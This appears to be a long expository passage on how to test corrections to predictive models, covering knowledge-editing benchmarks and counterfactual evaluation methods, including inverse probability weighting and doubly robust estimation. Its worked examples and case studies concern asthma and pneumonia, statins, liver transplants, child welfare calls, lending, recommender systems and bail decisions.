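Research in 2026 introduced harder tests. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores new facts in a separate memory and reports that its advantage over other methods lasts through 5,000 successive edits. It also finds that methods with similar success on the edited question can differ in how well the model recalls the fact when the question is reworded. Other tests ask for a consequence of the new fact, such as where Grete Stern's husband was born. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) uses questions that may need several new facts at once. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) finds that success is high on the edited facts but much lower on multi-step questions,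 with a wider gap in smaller models. For models that reason about images and text, *CRANE* (2026) reports failures that the standard tests missed because they never examined the reasoning.

### Tests by the correction's own authors

The people who design a correction often also write its test. They know which wording their method handles, and they may tune the method until it passes. In *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing*, Malik (2026) corrected a classifier that had learned to associate words such as "black" with toxic comments. A program adjusted the classifier's weights and received a reward for accuracy on ordinary comments and on a synthetic test set that another team had designed to expose the bias. Accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.9% on ordinary comments and rose from 55.4% to 61.8% on the synthetic set.

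The gain on the synthetic set is real, but that set supplied both the reward and the final score. Even if the program never saw the final test examples, they came from the same source. The constructed test had therefore become same-distribution test data, and a correction could do well on it by fitting the habits of the people who wrote it.

The retraining by Bharadwaj and colleagues has a milder form of this problem, since GPT-4o generated both the training examples and the test pairs. Using human judges helps, but they too saw only examples of jargon or flattery that GPT-4o had generated.

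A correction is more convincing when it also works on data it wasn't derived from. Fein and colleagues derived their length correction from mathematics problems and applied it to the varied answers in RewardBench2, where it reduced the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and answer length from 0.61 to 0.07. Tests built from real conversations may also include faults that no author thought to write a pair for.

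Lamparth and Fein also worked on both 2026 papers about reward models, and in the second they retested the correction from the first. They used the five corrected reward models to pick the best of many generated answers, and quality fell in some settings for one of the models.

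## Estimating counterfactual performance from past records

A developer can write two versions of an answer, but once a hospital has admitted an asthmatic patient with pneumonia, nobody can observe whether that patient would have survived at home. That unknown result is a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened to the same case under a different treatment or decision.

If past records include even a few asthmatics whom doctors sent home, statisticians can sometimes use their outcomes to estimate how similar patients who went to hospital would have done at home. How well this works depends on why doctors sent those patients home and not others.

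### Three assumptions

Let a be the treatment of interest, here care at home, and Yᵃ the outcome a patient would have under it. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2025) shows how to score a model against Yᵃ under three standard assumptions from causal inference.

Consistency means that patients who received treatment a had the outcome Yᵃ. It fails when one entry in the records covers several treatments. For example, "outpatient" might mean daily visits from a nurse at one hospital and a packet of antibiotics at another. It also fails when one patient's treatment affects another's outcome, for instance if nurses have too many patients to visit.

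The assumption of no unmeasured confounding means that, among patients with the same recorded findings, those who went home and those who did not would have done equally well at home on average. It fails if doctors sent home the patients who looked strong but did not record how they looked.

Positivity means that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. If the treatment is hospital admission, positivity fails when hospitals admit everyone whose blood oxygen is below a certain level.

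Analysts can look for failures of positivity by counting cases. The records alone cannot rule out unmeasured confounding, so people who know how doctors made the decisions have to judge how likely it is. The records need to include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, but the model can use fewer findings. For example, a hospital could use detailed notes to test a model that uses only a handful of measurements once deployed.

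### Weighting the outpatients

In the invented population, all 1,000 asthmatics went to intensive care. Suppose instead that doctors treated 260 of them as outpatients, and that the records show how severe each patient's pneumonia was:

| | Severe pneumonia | Mild pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| All asthmatics | 600 | 400 |
| Treated as outpatients | 60 (10%) | 200 (50%) |
| Outpatients who died | 18 (30%) | 10 (5%) |

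Of the 260 outpatients, 28 died, or 10.8%. This understates the danger of sending everyone home, because doctors mostly sent home the mild cases.

Inverse probability weighting corrects for this by weighting each observed case by one divided by its probability of being observed. A severe patient had a 10% chance of going home, so each severe outpatient counts as ten people. A mild patient had a 50% chance, so each mild outpatient counts as two. The 18 deaths among severe outpatients then count as 180 and the 10 among mild outpatients count as 20, for a total of 200 deaths among 1,000 people, or 20%.

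We can score both models with the same weights. The original predicts a 5% risk for asthmatics and the corrected model 20%. For a patient who dies, the squared error is 0.9025 for the original and 0.64 for the corrected model. For a survivor, it is 0.0025 for the original and 0.04 for the corrected model. With 200 weighted deaths and 800 weighted survivors, the corrected model has the lower average error, 0.16 compared with 0.1825 for the original.

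Without the weights, the original model scores better on the same 260 outpatients, by 0.099 to 0.105. Scoring the models on some patients who received the right treatment is therefore not enough.

The correction is more accurate whenever the true death rate at home is above 12.5%, halfway between the two predictions. The estimate of 20% depends heavily on 18 deaths among 60 people, and its 95% interval runs from about 13% to 27%. These records would therefore barely support the direction of the correction, and they could not distinguish a true risk of 20% from 15% or 25%.

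### Three ways to estimate the score

The aim is to estimate the counterfactual squared error of a model f:

average of (Yᵃ − f(X))²

Let n be the number of patients in the test set, e(X) the probability that a patient with findings X receives treatment a, and h(X) the model's average squared error among such patients who receive it. Boyer and colleagues give three estimators:

weighted = (1/n) × sum over patients who received a of (Y − f(X))² / e(X)

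modelled loss = (1/n) × sum over all patients of h(X)

doubly robust = modelled loss + (1/n) × sum over patients who received a of [(Y − f(X))² − h(X)] / e(X)

Analysts usually have to estimate e(X) and h(X) from the data. The weighted estimator needs a correct e(X), which requires a good model of how doctors chose the treatment. The modelled loss needs a correct h(X), which for a yes-or-no outcome only requires a good model of who dies under the treatment. The doubly robust estimator works if either one is correct. All three need the three assumptions, but none needs f to be a good model, which matters because the developers want to test f.

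In the invented population, h(X) for the corrected model is 0.22 for severe patients and 0.07 for mild ones. Averaged over the 600 severe and 400 mild patients, this gives 0.16, as weighting did. Suppose the analysts leave severity out of the loss model and use the unweighted outpatient average, 0.105, for everyone. That estimate is wrong, but the doubly robust estimator corrects it with the weights. Severe outpatients have errors 0.115 above the modelled loss and stand for 600 people, while mild outpatients have errors 0.035 below it and stand for 400. The net adjustment is 0.055, which brings the estimate back to 0.16. If the analysts also leave severity out when they estimate e(X), the adjustment is zero and the estimate stays at 0.105.

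Boyer and colleagues ran simulations in which they could calculate each model's true error. In one, the goal was to predict outcomes without a treatment that about half the people had received. On the recorded outcomes, an ordinary model had a squared error of 2.9 and a model fitted with weights had 5.5. Their true errors without treatment were 3.6 and 1.0, so choosing by the usual score would have selected the much worse model. The weighted estimator of error matched both true values.

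Wrong weights can make an estimate less accurate than using no weights, though. In another simulation, the true squared error was 0.211, and the unweighted estimate from the recorded outcomes was 0.207. Weighting with a wrong model of who received treatment gave 0.221. The doubly robust estimator, with the same wrong weights but a correct model of the outcome, gave 0.212.

### If no severe patient ever went home

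Suppose hospitals had admitted every severe asthmatic. The only outpatients would then be the 200 mild cases, of whom 10 died. The weight for a severe patient would be one divided by zero, and there would be no severe outpatient to apply it to. The death rate of severe patients at home could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the rate for all the asthmatics could be anything from 2% to 62%. The correction performs better if more than 17.5% of severe patients would die at home, but the records contain no data on that rate.

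A program that models the loss may still produce an estimate by extending the pattern from mild patients to severe ones. If it uses the same 5% death rate for severe patients, it will estimate an error of 0.0475 for the original model and 0.07 for the corrected one, which favors the original. Analysts who look only at the final score would not notice that this result comes from an assumption.

The estimate is also unreliable when a group is nearly empty. If 1% of the severe patients had gone home instead of 10%, six people would represent all 600, and one more or one fewer death among them would change the estimated death rate for all the asthmatics by ten percentage points.

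### Statins and heart disease

Boyer and colleagues also applied their method to real records. The American guidelines they follow recommend statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, for certain people whose risk of heart disease without them is above 7.5%, so doctors need to know the risk without statins. But some people in past records started taking statins, which prevented some heart attacks and strokes, so an ordinary model tends to underestimate the untreated risk. This resembles the asthma problem, with statins in place of intensive care.

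The data came from 4,149 people in six American communities who had no history of heart disease or statin use. Over ten years, 288 of them had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease. The team fitted two models to half of the people, using the same measurements, such as age, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. The ordinary model ignored statins. For the corrected one, the team stopped counting people once they started on statins and gave more weight to similar people who had not. These are the scores on the other half:

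| Scoring method | Squared error, ordinary model | Squared error, corrected model | AUC, ordinary model | AUC, corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.710 | 0.708 |
| Modelled loss | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.719 | 0.727 |
| Weighted | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.753 | 0.778 |
| Doubly robust | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.740 | 0.751 |

The corrected model scored slightly worse than the ordinary model on the recorded outcomes, but better on both measures under all three counterfactual estimates. Its predictions also matched the estimated statin-free risk more closely, while the ordinary model's were generally too low.

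The evidence is weaker than the agreement suggests. By the doubly robust estimate, the corrected model's squared error is lower by 0.003, and the standard error of each score is 0.005 or 0.006. The difference is probably more certain than the separate scores, since both models face the same people, but the published figures don't show by how much. The three methods should also give the same answer apart from chance. Boyer and colleagues point out that they differ by two to three standard errors, so at least one of the models behind them is probably wrong. (Their text also states that the AUC was lower without statins, but the figures in their table are higher.)

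### Outcomes over years

Patients who start a treatment late spend part of the study untreated. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, extend weighting to such cases and test it on the American liver transplant waiting list. Their models predict each patient's three-year risk of dying or of leaving the list because of worsening health, first assuming a transplant now and then assuming no transplant at all.

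To score the no-transplant predictions, the team followed each patient until a transplant and ignored everything after it, a step they call artificial censoring. Surgeons don't choose transplant patients at random, so patients who keep waiting differ from those who are censored. To correct for this, the team weighted the remaining patients. At each visit, they multiplied a patient's weight by one divided by the probability of still having no transplant, given the patient's condition at that time. A patient with an 80% chance of remaining without a transplant at each of three visits has a weight of 1/0.8³, or about 2.

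The data covered 43,190 people who joined the list between 2014 and April 2019. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. Keogh and van Geloven compared their method with a simpler one that scores the model only on patients who actually followed each plan:

| | No transplant, weighted | No transplant, simple | Transplant, weighted | Transplant, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
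| Observed risk divided by predicted risk | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| C-index | 0.749 | 0.756 | 0.561 | 0.587 |
| Scaled Brier score | 66.8% | 18.2% | 12.0% | 0.5% |

The C-index is similar to AUC but compares how soon patients had the bad outcome. The scaled Brier score is the percentage by which a model reduces squared error compared with giving everyone the average risk. The simple method would have made the transplant model look useless by the scaled Brier score, although it hardly changed the C-index. Even with weighting, the transplant model's C-index is only a little above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The models can identify patients who are in danger without a new liver, but are much worse at predicting who will do well with one.

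These scores probably overstate performance somewhat. The team set aside 30% of the data for testing, but the test data include 27,929 of the 43,190 patients. Patients could enter the data at several dates, so many probably appear in both the training and the test data.

Keogh and van Geloven also deliberately broke each assumption in simulations. This biased the weighted scores, but in one set of simulations they were still closer to the truth than the simple method's scores in 58 of 64 comparisons. Developers rarely make such checks. Keogh and van Geloven cite a review of 13 studies that made predictions of this kind, none of which had tested how well its predictions performed.

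### Calls to a child-welfare hotline

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) studies more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. For each call, workers decide whether to investigate the family. A useful risk score would estimate how likely the family is to be reported again within six months if the workers do not investigate.

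An ordinary model learns from all past calls, including those about families whom an investigation helped, so it treats such families as low risk. The team's corrected model learned only from calls that workers had not investigated. The ordinary model scored better on the recorded outcomes, the two were about equal on uninvestigated calls alone, and the corrected model scored better on the doubly robust estimates. In a simulation where the team knew the true answer, the doubly robust estimates came closest to it, while the wrong model ranked higher on the recorded outcomes.

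Nobody knows the true answer for the real calls, so Coston and colleagues compared the models' scores with what social workers did later. If the workers judge risk well, the families whose children they removed should have the highest scores, and the families they never investigated the lowest. The corrected model's scores followed this order. The ordinary model gave more high scores to the uninvestigated families than to any other group. If each model had flagged half of the calls, about the share that workers investigated, the corrected model would have caught 73% of the cases that ended with a child's removal, and the ordinary model a little over half.

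This check is useful because it doesn't depend on the estimators. But it assumes that the workers were right, and a model that had learned the workers' prejudices could also pass. Unmeasured confounding is also possible. The records hold over 1,000 details per call, and Coston and colleagues think these cover most of what the workers use, but a worker also hears how frightened a caller sounds.

They suggest leaving out cases where the past decision was nearly certain, which solves the positivity problem. They argue that a worker who always makes the same decision in such cases doesn't need a risk score. That makes sense for a tool that advises the same workers about the same choices. Leaving those cases out would be dangerous for the asthma rule, because hospitals almost always admitted asthmatics and the model might change that.

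Recorded outcomes can also mislead people who check a model for fairness. In an example from Coston and colleagues, every tutored pupil passes an exam, but tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor appears to raise more false alarms about boys, because some of the boys it flagged passed with help. A developer who equalised the false alarms would make the model less accurate. In Coston and colleagues' experiments, existing fairness methods could make the groups less equal when predictions were compared with what would have happened without help.

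### How much hidden confounding would change the answer?

Records can't rule out unmeasured confounding, but analysts can use sensitivity analysis to find how strong it would have to be to reverse the result. In *Vector incremental treatment effects* (2026), for example, analysts choose a number Γ that limits the factor by which the true risk under a treatment may differ from the risk seen in similar people who received it. Setting Γ to 1 assumes no unmeasured confounding, and larger values give a range of possible answers instead of one.

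A version of this idea is easy to work out for the invented asthmatics. Suppose that the patients whom doctors admitted would have died at home at between 1/Γ and Γ times the rate of outpatients with equally severe pneumonia:

| Γ | Lowest possible death rate at home | Highest possible death rate at home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| 2 | 11.4% | 37.2% |

The correction performs worse than the original model only if the rate is below 12.5%, which requires Γ to be about 1.8 or more. The admitted patients would also have to be hardier than the ones doctors sent home, which is unlikely because doctors usually try to admit the frailer patients. Hidden confounding is therefore more likely to mean that 20% is too low, which would strengthen the case for a correction but make its size less certain.

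It is hard to judge whether a Γ of 1.8 is large. *Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) expresses hidden confounding as a multiple of measured confounding. For the invented patients, ignoring severity lowers the estimate by 9.2 points, from 20% to 10.8%. An unrecorded factor would have to lower the estimate by 7.5 points to reverse the result, so it would need to matter about 0.8 times as much as severity. A doctor can more easily judge whether such a factor is likely to exist than whether Γ exceeds 1.8.

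Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, calculate ranges for measures of a model's performance, including its squared error and false alarm rate. They applied the method to personal loans at a large Australian bank, which learns whether applicants repay only if they take out a loan. An analysis that ignored hidden confounding suggested that a credit score was more accurate for people with higher incomes. They then calculated how much confounding would make this difference disappear, called the "breakdown" level, so that people who know the bank can judge whether that amount is realistic. They also built new credit scores under different assumptions about confounding, and these differed considerably in which applicants they classed as risky.

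Their method still requires positivity. If the bank had never lent to a certain kind of applicant, developers would have to rely on a limit they chose themselves, without any observed repayments to base it on.

### Does the asthma correction hold up?

Every asthmatic in the pneumonia records from the 1990s was an inpatient, so positivity fails and weighting cannot estimate how asthmatics would have fared as outpatients. The correction relies on the claims that asthmatics in hospital die less often and that the care they receive is the reason. Other clinical studies can help test both claims.

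Several studies find the same pattern. Zein, Love and Erzurum (2017), in *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality*, examined American inpatients with pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections. Their 2012 sample included 23,386 asthmatics and more than 200,000 other patients, according to *asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality*, an article on Consult QD, a Cleveland Clinic site for physicians. The team adjusted for factors including age, income and other illnesses, but not for the care patients received. For COVID-19, *The Risk of COVID-19 Related Hospitalsation, Intensive Care Unit Admission and Mortality* combined earlier studies and found that asthmatics had 17% lower odds of dying after adjustment for at least one other illness, but the result was no longer statistically clear when the team left out a single study.

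The pattern does not appear in every study. *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, 2014) followed 4,079 people with pneumonia, of whom 139 had asthma. The asthmatics were nine years younger on average and had less severe pneumonia, yet their mortality was similar to the other patients'. This study is the closest match to the original problem, but 139 patients are too few to rule out a moderate difference in mortality in either direction.

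In *Differences between asthmatics and nonasthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection*, Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues (2012) looked for the reason by studying 1,520 patients with swine flu in 75 British hospitals. About 17% of the patients had pneumonia. Of the asthmatics, 11.2% died or needed intensive or high-dependency care, compared with 19.8% of the others. The asthmatics did not have milder cases, since more of them needed oxygen on arrival (36.4% against 26%) and they were just as likely to have pneumonia.

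This fits poorly with the idea that intensive care protects asthmatics, because fewer of them died or received it. It fits better with the Pittsburgh doctors' other explanation, that asthmatics seek help early. Asthmatics in the British study were more likely to reach hospital within four days of first symptoms, and about half were already using inhaled steroids, which reduce inflammation in the lungs.

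Myles and colleagues conclude that steroids and early admission explain the difference, but their results don't establish this. The odds ratio, which is 1 when two groups have equal odds of a bad outcome, was 0.51 before they adjusted for these factors and 0.62 afterwards. By their own standard, a full explanation would have brought it close to 1. The adjusted interval, 0.36 to 1.05, includes both 1 and the original 0.51.

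Another way to test the intensive-care explanation is to compare patients who all received intensive care. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes this comparison for 2,469 patients with severe sepsis, adjusting for how ill they were and whether they were on a ventilator on the first day. Patients with stable asthma died within 28 days at 0.65 times the rate of patients without asthma (interval 0.44 to 0.97). The 17 patients having an asthma attack died at 1.82 times the rate of patients without asthma, but with so few patients the interval is wide, from 0.80 to 4.10.

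All the patients were in intensive care, so access to it can't explain the difference between them, but doctors may have admitted asthmatics when they were less ill in ways the severity scores missed. Huang and colleagues consider their result robust because a hidden factor would need a risk ratio of about 2 to explain it away. That figure applies to the central estimate of 0.65, and by the same formula a ratio of about 1.2 would be enough to make the interval include no effect.

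Asthma may also help people fight infection. Zein and colleagues describe immune responses that are more active in people with asthma and that improved survival in infected mice. If these responses protect people strongly enough, reality is closer to the invented world in which asthma is harmless, and raising asthmatics' predicted risk would be a mistake.

Sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, raises the same problem as asthma. *Association of obstructive sleep apnea with outcomes in hospitalized patients with pneumonia* covers 4.9 million American hospital stays between 2018 and 2020. Patients with sleep apnoea died less often than those without it (3.3% against 4.8%), despite having more other illnesses. The difference remained after adjustment for age, obesity and other factors, which did not include treatment. A model trained on such records could learn to associate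 sleep apnoea with a lower risk of death from pneumonia, and developers would again have to decide whether to remove the pattern.

None of these studies followed asthmatics whom doctors treated at home. Adjusting for care can show whether asthmatics did better because they received more of it, but not how they would have done without it. Myles and colleagues suspect that in some asthmatics the flu had set off an asthma attack, which hospitals can treat more effectively than a severe infection. These patients might do badly if a doctor sent them home untreated, even though they would do well in hospital.

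The evidence therefore supports removing asthma's apparent protective effect from an admissions model, but not raising every asthmatic's predicted risk. Setting the effect to zero, as Wang and colleagues did, is easier to defend than adding some chosen amount of risk for asthma. A better correction might distinguish between stable asthma and an asthma attack, which would require more than a single yes-or-no entry for asthma.

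## Randomised data and trials

Estimates from past records usually depend on the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. If a coin toss decides which patients go home, statisticians can drop that assumption, because the toss is unrelated to anything about the patient, recorded or not.

In the invented population, the 260 asthmatics doctors sent home were mostly mild cases, so statisticians needed weights to get from the group's 10.8% death rate to the true 20%. If doctors had chosen the 260 by coin flip, about 156 would have had severe pneumonia and 104 mild, the same mix as in the whole population. About 52 would have died, which gives the 20% rate without weights. The 95% interval would run from about 15% to 25%, above the 12.5% death rate at which the correction becomes more accurate than the original model.

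But only about 13 of those 260 people would have died in intensive care, so the estimate would cost about 39 lives.

Developers can randomise either the decision or the model. Randomising the decision gives them outcomes for a fair sample of cases, which they can use to score the original model, the corrected one and any model they build later. Randomising which model is in use shows what happens to people under each one, including whether doctors follow its advice, but only for the models in the trial.

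### Loans approved at random

A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels because the records contain them only for cases that received a certain decision. Held-out data from past loans have the same gap, so they can't show how well a model would perform on the kind of applicant the lender used to refuse.

Monedo, an online lender, filled this gap by approving some applications in Spain at random. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues analysed the results in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024). Of the 39,579 applicants Monedo had accepted in the ordinary way, 39% fell behind on repayments for at least three months in a row, compared with 66% of the 1,967 it approved at random.

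Monedo had historically accepted 20 to 40% of applicants. If 39% of those it accepted were bad risks, compared with 66% of all applicants, then between about 73% and 84% of those it refused were bad risks. So perhaps a fifth of the people it refused would have repaid.

The team trained credit-scoring models on accepted applicants, estimated their performance in four ways, and compared the estimates with the models' actual performance on the random sample. The last column is about the share of bad loans if the lender accepts the safest 20 to 40% of applicants.

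| How the team estimated performance | Typical error in AUC | Typical error in share of bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants only | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
| Accepted applicants, reweighted | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
| Doubly robust | – | 11.7 points |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

The true AUC was about 0.80, so an error of 0.12 is large. Reweighting, a form of inverse probability weighting, hardly helped, and it cannot correct for kinds of applicant the lender never accepted. The doubly robust estimator did worst. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute this to the 2,409 features recorded for each applicant and to the changes they had to make to apply the estimator to loans. The team needed the random loans to discover that these methods failed here.

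Bayesian evaluation, the team's own method, fills in refused applicants' missing outcomes at random. It takes each refused applicant's chance of default from an earlier credit score, uses that probability to assign default or repayment, and scores the model on accepted and refused applicants together. It repeats this many times and averages the results. The method depends on the earlier scores, but in simulations it worked better than testing on accepted applicants alone, even when the team had badly corrupted those scores.

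The random loans also showed which corrections to the training data worked. Of the nine the team tried, five did worse overall than no correction. The worst labelled every refused applicant a bad risk, which lowered the AUC from 0.798 to 0.668. The best was again the team's own. It guesses labels only for refused applicants who are neither too similar to the accepted ones nor too different, and only where a simple model is confident. It raised the AUC to 0.817 and lowered the share of bad loans from 23.9% to 22.1%.

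The 0.018 gain in AUC is less certain than the published standard errors of about 0.001 suggest, because those errors come from resampling the same 1,967 borrowers. By a standard formula, an AUC measured on that many people has a standard error of about 0.01. The difference between the two models is more certain than either score because both were tested on the same borrowers, but the gain is still modest and comes from one sample from one lender.

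Such data are expensive. About 1,298 of the random loans went bad, roughly 530 more than the 767 or so among the same number of ordinary approvals. The paper's profit calculation assumes an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest and, in its central case, that the lender recovers half of what a defaulter owes. Under those assumptions, a bad loan brings in $220 less than a good one, so the random sample cost roughly $117,000 more than ordinary lending.

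Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better training data would add $2.97 of profit per loan, while using Bayesian evaluation to decide what share of applicants to accept would add $29.27. The second figure may be too high, because it is 7.8% of the average loan and they elsewhere put the largest possible gain at 5.67%, or about $21. Even at $21, a lender that used random loans to choose an equally good acceptance rate would recover the cost of those random loans within about 5,500 loans.

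### Songs, coats and videos

Recommender systems have a similar gap, because people mostly rate things they chose. Zhu, Ma and Li (2023), in *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems*, give an example with two horror fans and two romance fans. Each fan gives five stars to films in their preferred genre and hates the other genre, but they have rated only films they like, so every recorded rating is a five. A model that predicts five stars for everything has no error on these ratings, including any held out for testing.

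Suppose each viewer would give five stars to half the films and one star to the rest, but rates only the films they love. A model that predicts five stars for everything has no error on the recorded ratings, but its average squared error is 8 when viewers and films are paired at random. A model that predicts three stars for everything has an average squared error of 4 in both cases, so it looks much worse on the recorded ratings even though it is more accurate on the random pairs.

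The remedy is to show people items at random and record their ratings. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2018) compares this to a clinical trial in which the film is the treatment and the rating is the outcome. People often choose films by directors they like and then enjoy them. Random assignment stops the director, or any other reason for choosing a film, from affecting which films people see, so researchers don't need to list those reasons.

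Three public datasets contain such random test data, which Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRand*, describe:

| Dataset | Random items | How the data arose |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | 54,000 ratings | 5,400 people each rated 10 of 1,000 songs |
| Coat | 4,640 ratings | 290 people each rated 16 of 300 coats |
| KuaiRand | 1,186,059 videos shown | The Kuaishou app swapped random videos into people's feeds for two weeks |

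Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding System-Induced Biases in Recommender Systems with A Randomized Dataset*, count a song as liked if it gets more than three stars out of five. By their figures, people liked about 40% of the songs in the ordinary Yahoo! data but only about 9% of the randomly chosen ones. Because users like so few random recommendations, making them annoys users and costs the platform money, so companies collect little random data.

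Showing people random items does not make those people a random sample. Gao and colleagues started with more than 200,000 users and kept the 27,285 who had seen at least ten random videos, who are probably heavier users than average. The random videos came from a pool of 7,583, while the same users' ordinary feeds drew on 32 million. Users did not know about the experiment, which makes their reactions more natural, but nobody asked for their consent to this particular test.

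### One recommender, two tests

Kang, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *BPL*, trained recommenders on ordinary ratings from Yahoo! R3, Coat and KuaiRec and tested them in two ways. One test used a tenth of the ordinary ratings. The other used random ratings or, for KuaiRec, ratings from a group of users who were shown every video in a set. Methods that correct for people's choice of items had smaller errors than the uncorrected model on the random or complete ratings but larger errors on the ordinary ones, so a developer with only the ordinary test would have rejected them.

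But the drop on the ordinary test partly reflected a real loss of accuracy. When the team sorted the random Yahoo! ratings by how likely a user would have been to rate each song anyway, the corrected model did much better on unlikely songs but worse on likely ones, the music people tend to choose. In the asthma case, the lower score would mislead anyone deciding on admissions, but a music service would have to weigh the lost accuracy on likely songs against better predictions for unfamiliar ones.

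Some corrections improve performance on both random and ordinary test data. Liu and colleagues trained models on ordinary ratings together with 5,400 random ones. On random test ratings, the AUC was 0.728 for the uncorrected model, 0.750 for an earlier correction called AutoDebias and 0.758 for their own. These two corrections also did best on ordinary test ratings. A model trained on the 5,400 random ratings alone reached only 0.563, so a small random sample is a poor substitute for ordinary data, though adding it to ordinary data can improve a model.

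Ordinary test data don't always overstate a model's performance. Khatami, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation*, tested one uncorrected model on Coat's ordinary ratings and on its ratings of randomly chosen coats. The model's AUC was higher on the random coats (0.791 against 0.751), and so was its precision, the share of coats it predicted people would like that they did like (66% against 45%). Its recall, the share of liked coats that it identified, was much lower (22% against 70%). Developers therefore can't allow for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount. Two corrections to the training data left the AUC on random coats at 0.789 and 0.788, no better than before.

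### The wrong score on the right data

Users see only a few recommendations, so developers often measure recall at 5, the share of everything a person likes that the model places in that person's top five. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Debias Can Be Unreliable*, found that the usual way of calculating it on random items can put models in the wrong order. They worked with KuaiRec data on 1,411 users and 3,327 videos, where they could also calculate the true value:

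| Model | Usual score on random items | True recall at 5 | Repaired estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.486 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| Inverse weighting | 0.489 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Doubly robust | 0.485 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| AutoDebias | 0.518 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| DNS | 0.529 | 0.024 | 0.025 |

By the usual score DNS is the best of the five, but its true recall is the lowest.

The usual evaluation method ranks only the items in each user's random sample. If a user has rated 80 random videos, reaching the top five of those 80 is about as hard as reaching the top 208 of all 3,327. Yahoo! R3 has ten random songs per person, so a song only has to rank in the top half to reach the top five. The score therefore measures whether a model can roughly separate good items from bad, but users depend on the few items it ranks highest.

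The repair uses the model's predictions for every item, which developers always have. They rank all 3,327 videos for a user, note the score of the sixth, and calculate what share of the videos the user liked in the random sample score higher. Averaging this share over users gives the estimate. This works because the liked videos in a random sample are a random sample of all the videos a user likes. If 4% of all the videos the user likes are in the model's top five, then on average 4% of the sampled ones will be too.

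The estimate is right on average but can be noisy. If people like 9% of random songs, a sample of ten will include fewer than one liked song per person on average, and about four people in ten will have none and contribute nothing to the estimate. With that caution, two well-known corrections scored below the uncorrected model on the repaired estimates for Yahoo! R3. Inverse weighting scored 0.010 and the doubly robust method 0.008, compared with 0.013 for the uncorrected model. The usual score had placed the doubly robust method above the uncorrected model.

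### Lenient and strict judges

Sometimes existing data is already randomised. In many courts, defendants come before whichever judge is on duty, so lenient and strict judges see similar people. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used this to study bail in New York City, where judges decide whether to jail or release defendants before trial. The labels are selective because someone in jail has no chance to miss a court date.

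"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" describes a model trained on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56% of those released missed court.

To compare the model with the judges, the team started with the people whom the most lenient judges had released. The model chose more of these people to jail until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter group of judges. Everyone the lenient judges had released had a recorded outcome, so the team could count missed court dates without guessing. At that rate, the model prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges did.

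The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which using the model either reduces crime (including missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduces the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures are less secure because they depend on estimated outcomes for people the judges had jailed.

The comparison between judges can test a model that jails more people than the lenient judges, but not one that releases people whom every judge would jail. It also assumes that lenient judges are as good as strict ones at noticing things that are not in the records. And judges may have aims other than preventing missed court dates, so a model that beats them on that measure may not make better decisions.

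Hospitals could use differences between doctors in the same way. Suppose the rota assigns asthmatics to doctors more or less at random. Strict doctors send 10% of them home and 6% of their patients die, while lenient doctors send 30% home and 8% die. Lenient doctors send home 20 more patients per 100 and have two more deaths, so going home raised the risk for those 20 by ten percentage points on average. This estimate covers only patients about whom doctors disagree, and it would be wrong if lenient doctors also gave worse care in other ways. The method can't be used on the pneumonia records behind the asthma rule, because they include only inpatients.

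### Trials of the tool itself

An accurate model may still not change decisions or outcomes. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave a judge risk scores for a randomly chosen group of arrested people and withheld them for the rest. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports preliminary data in which the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the defendants did afterwards. If providing the scores made so little difference, correcting them would probably have made even less.

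There is also a trial in pneumonia. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia*, derived a points system from the same 14,199 inpatients as in the asthma case. The system neither adds nor subtracts points for asthma, so it treats asthma as the model does with its asthma term deleted.

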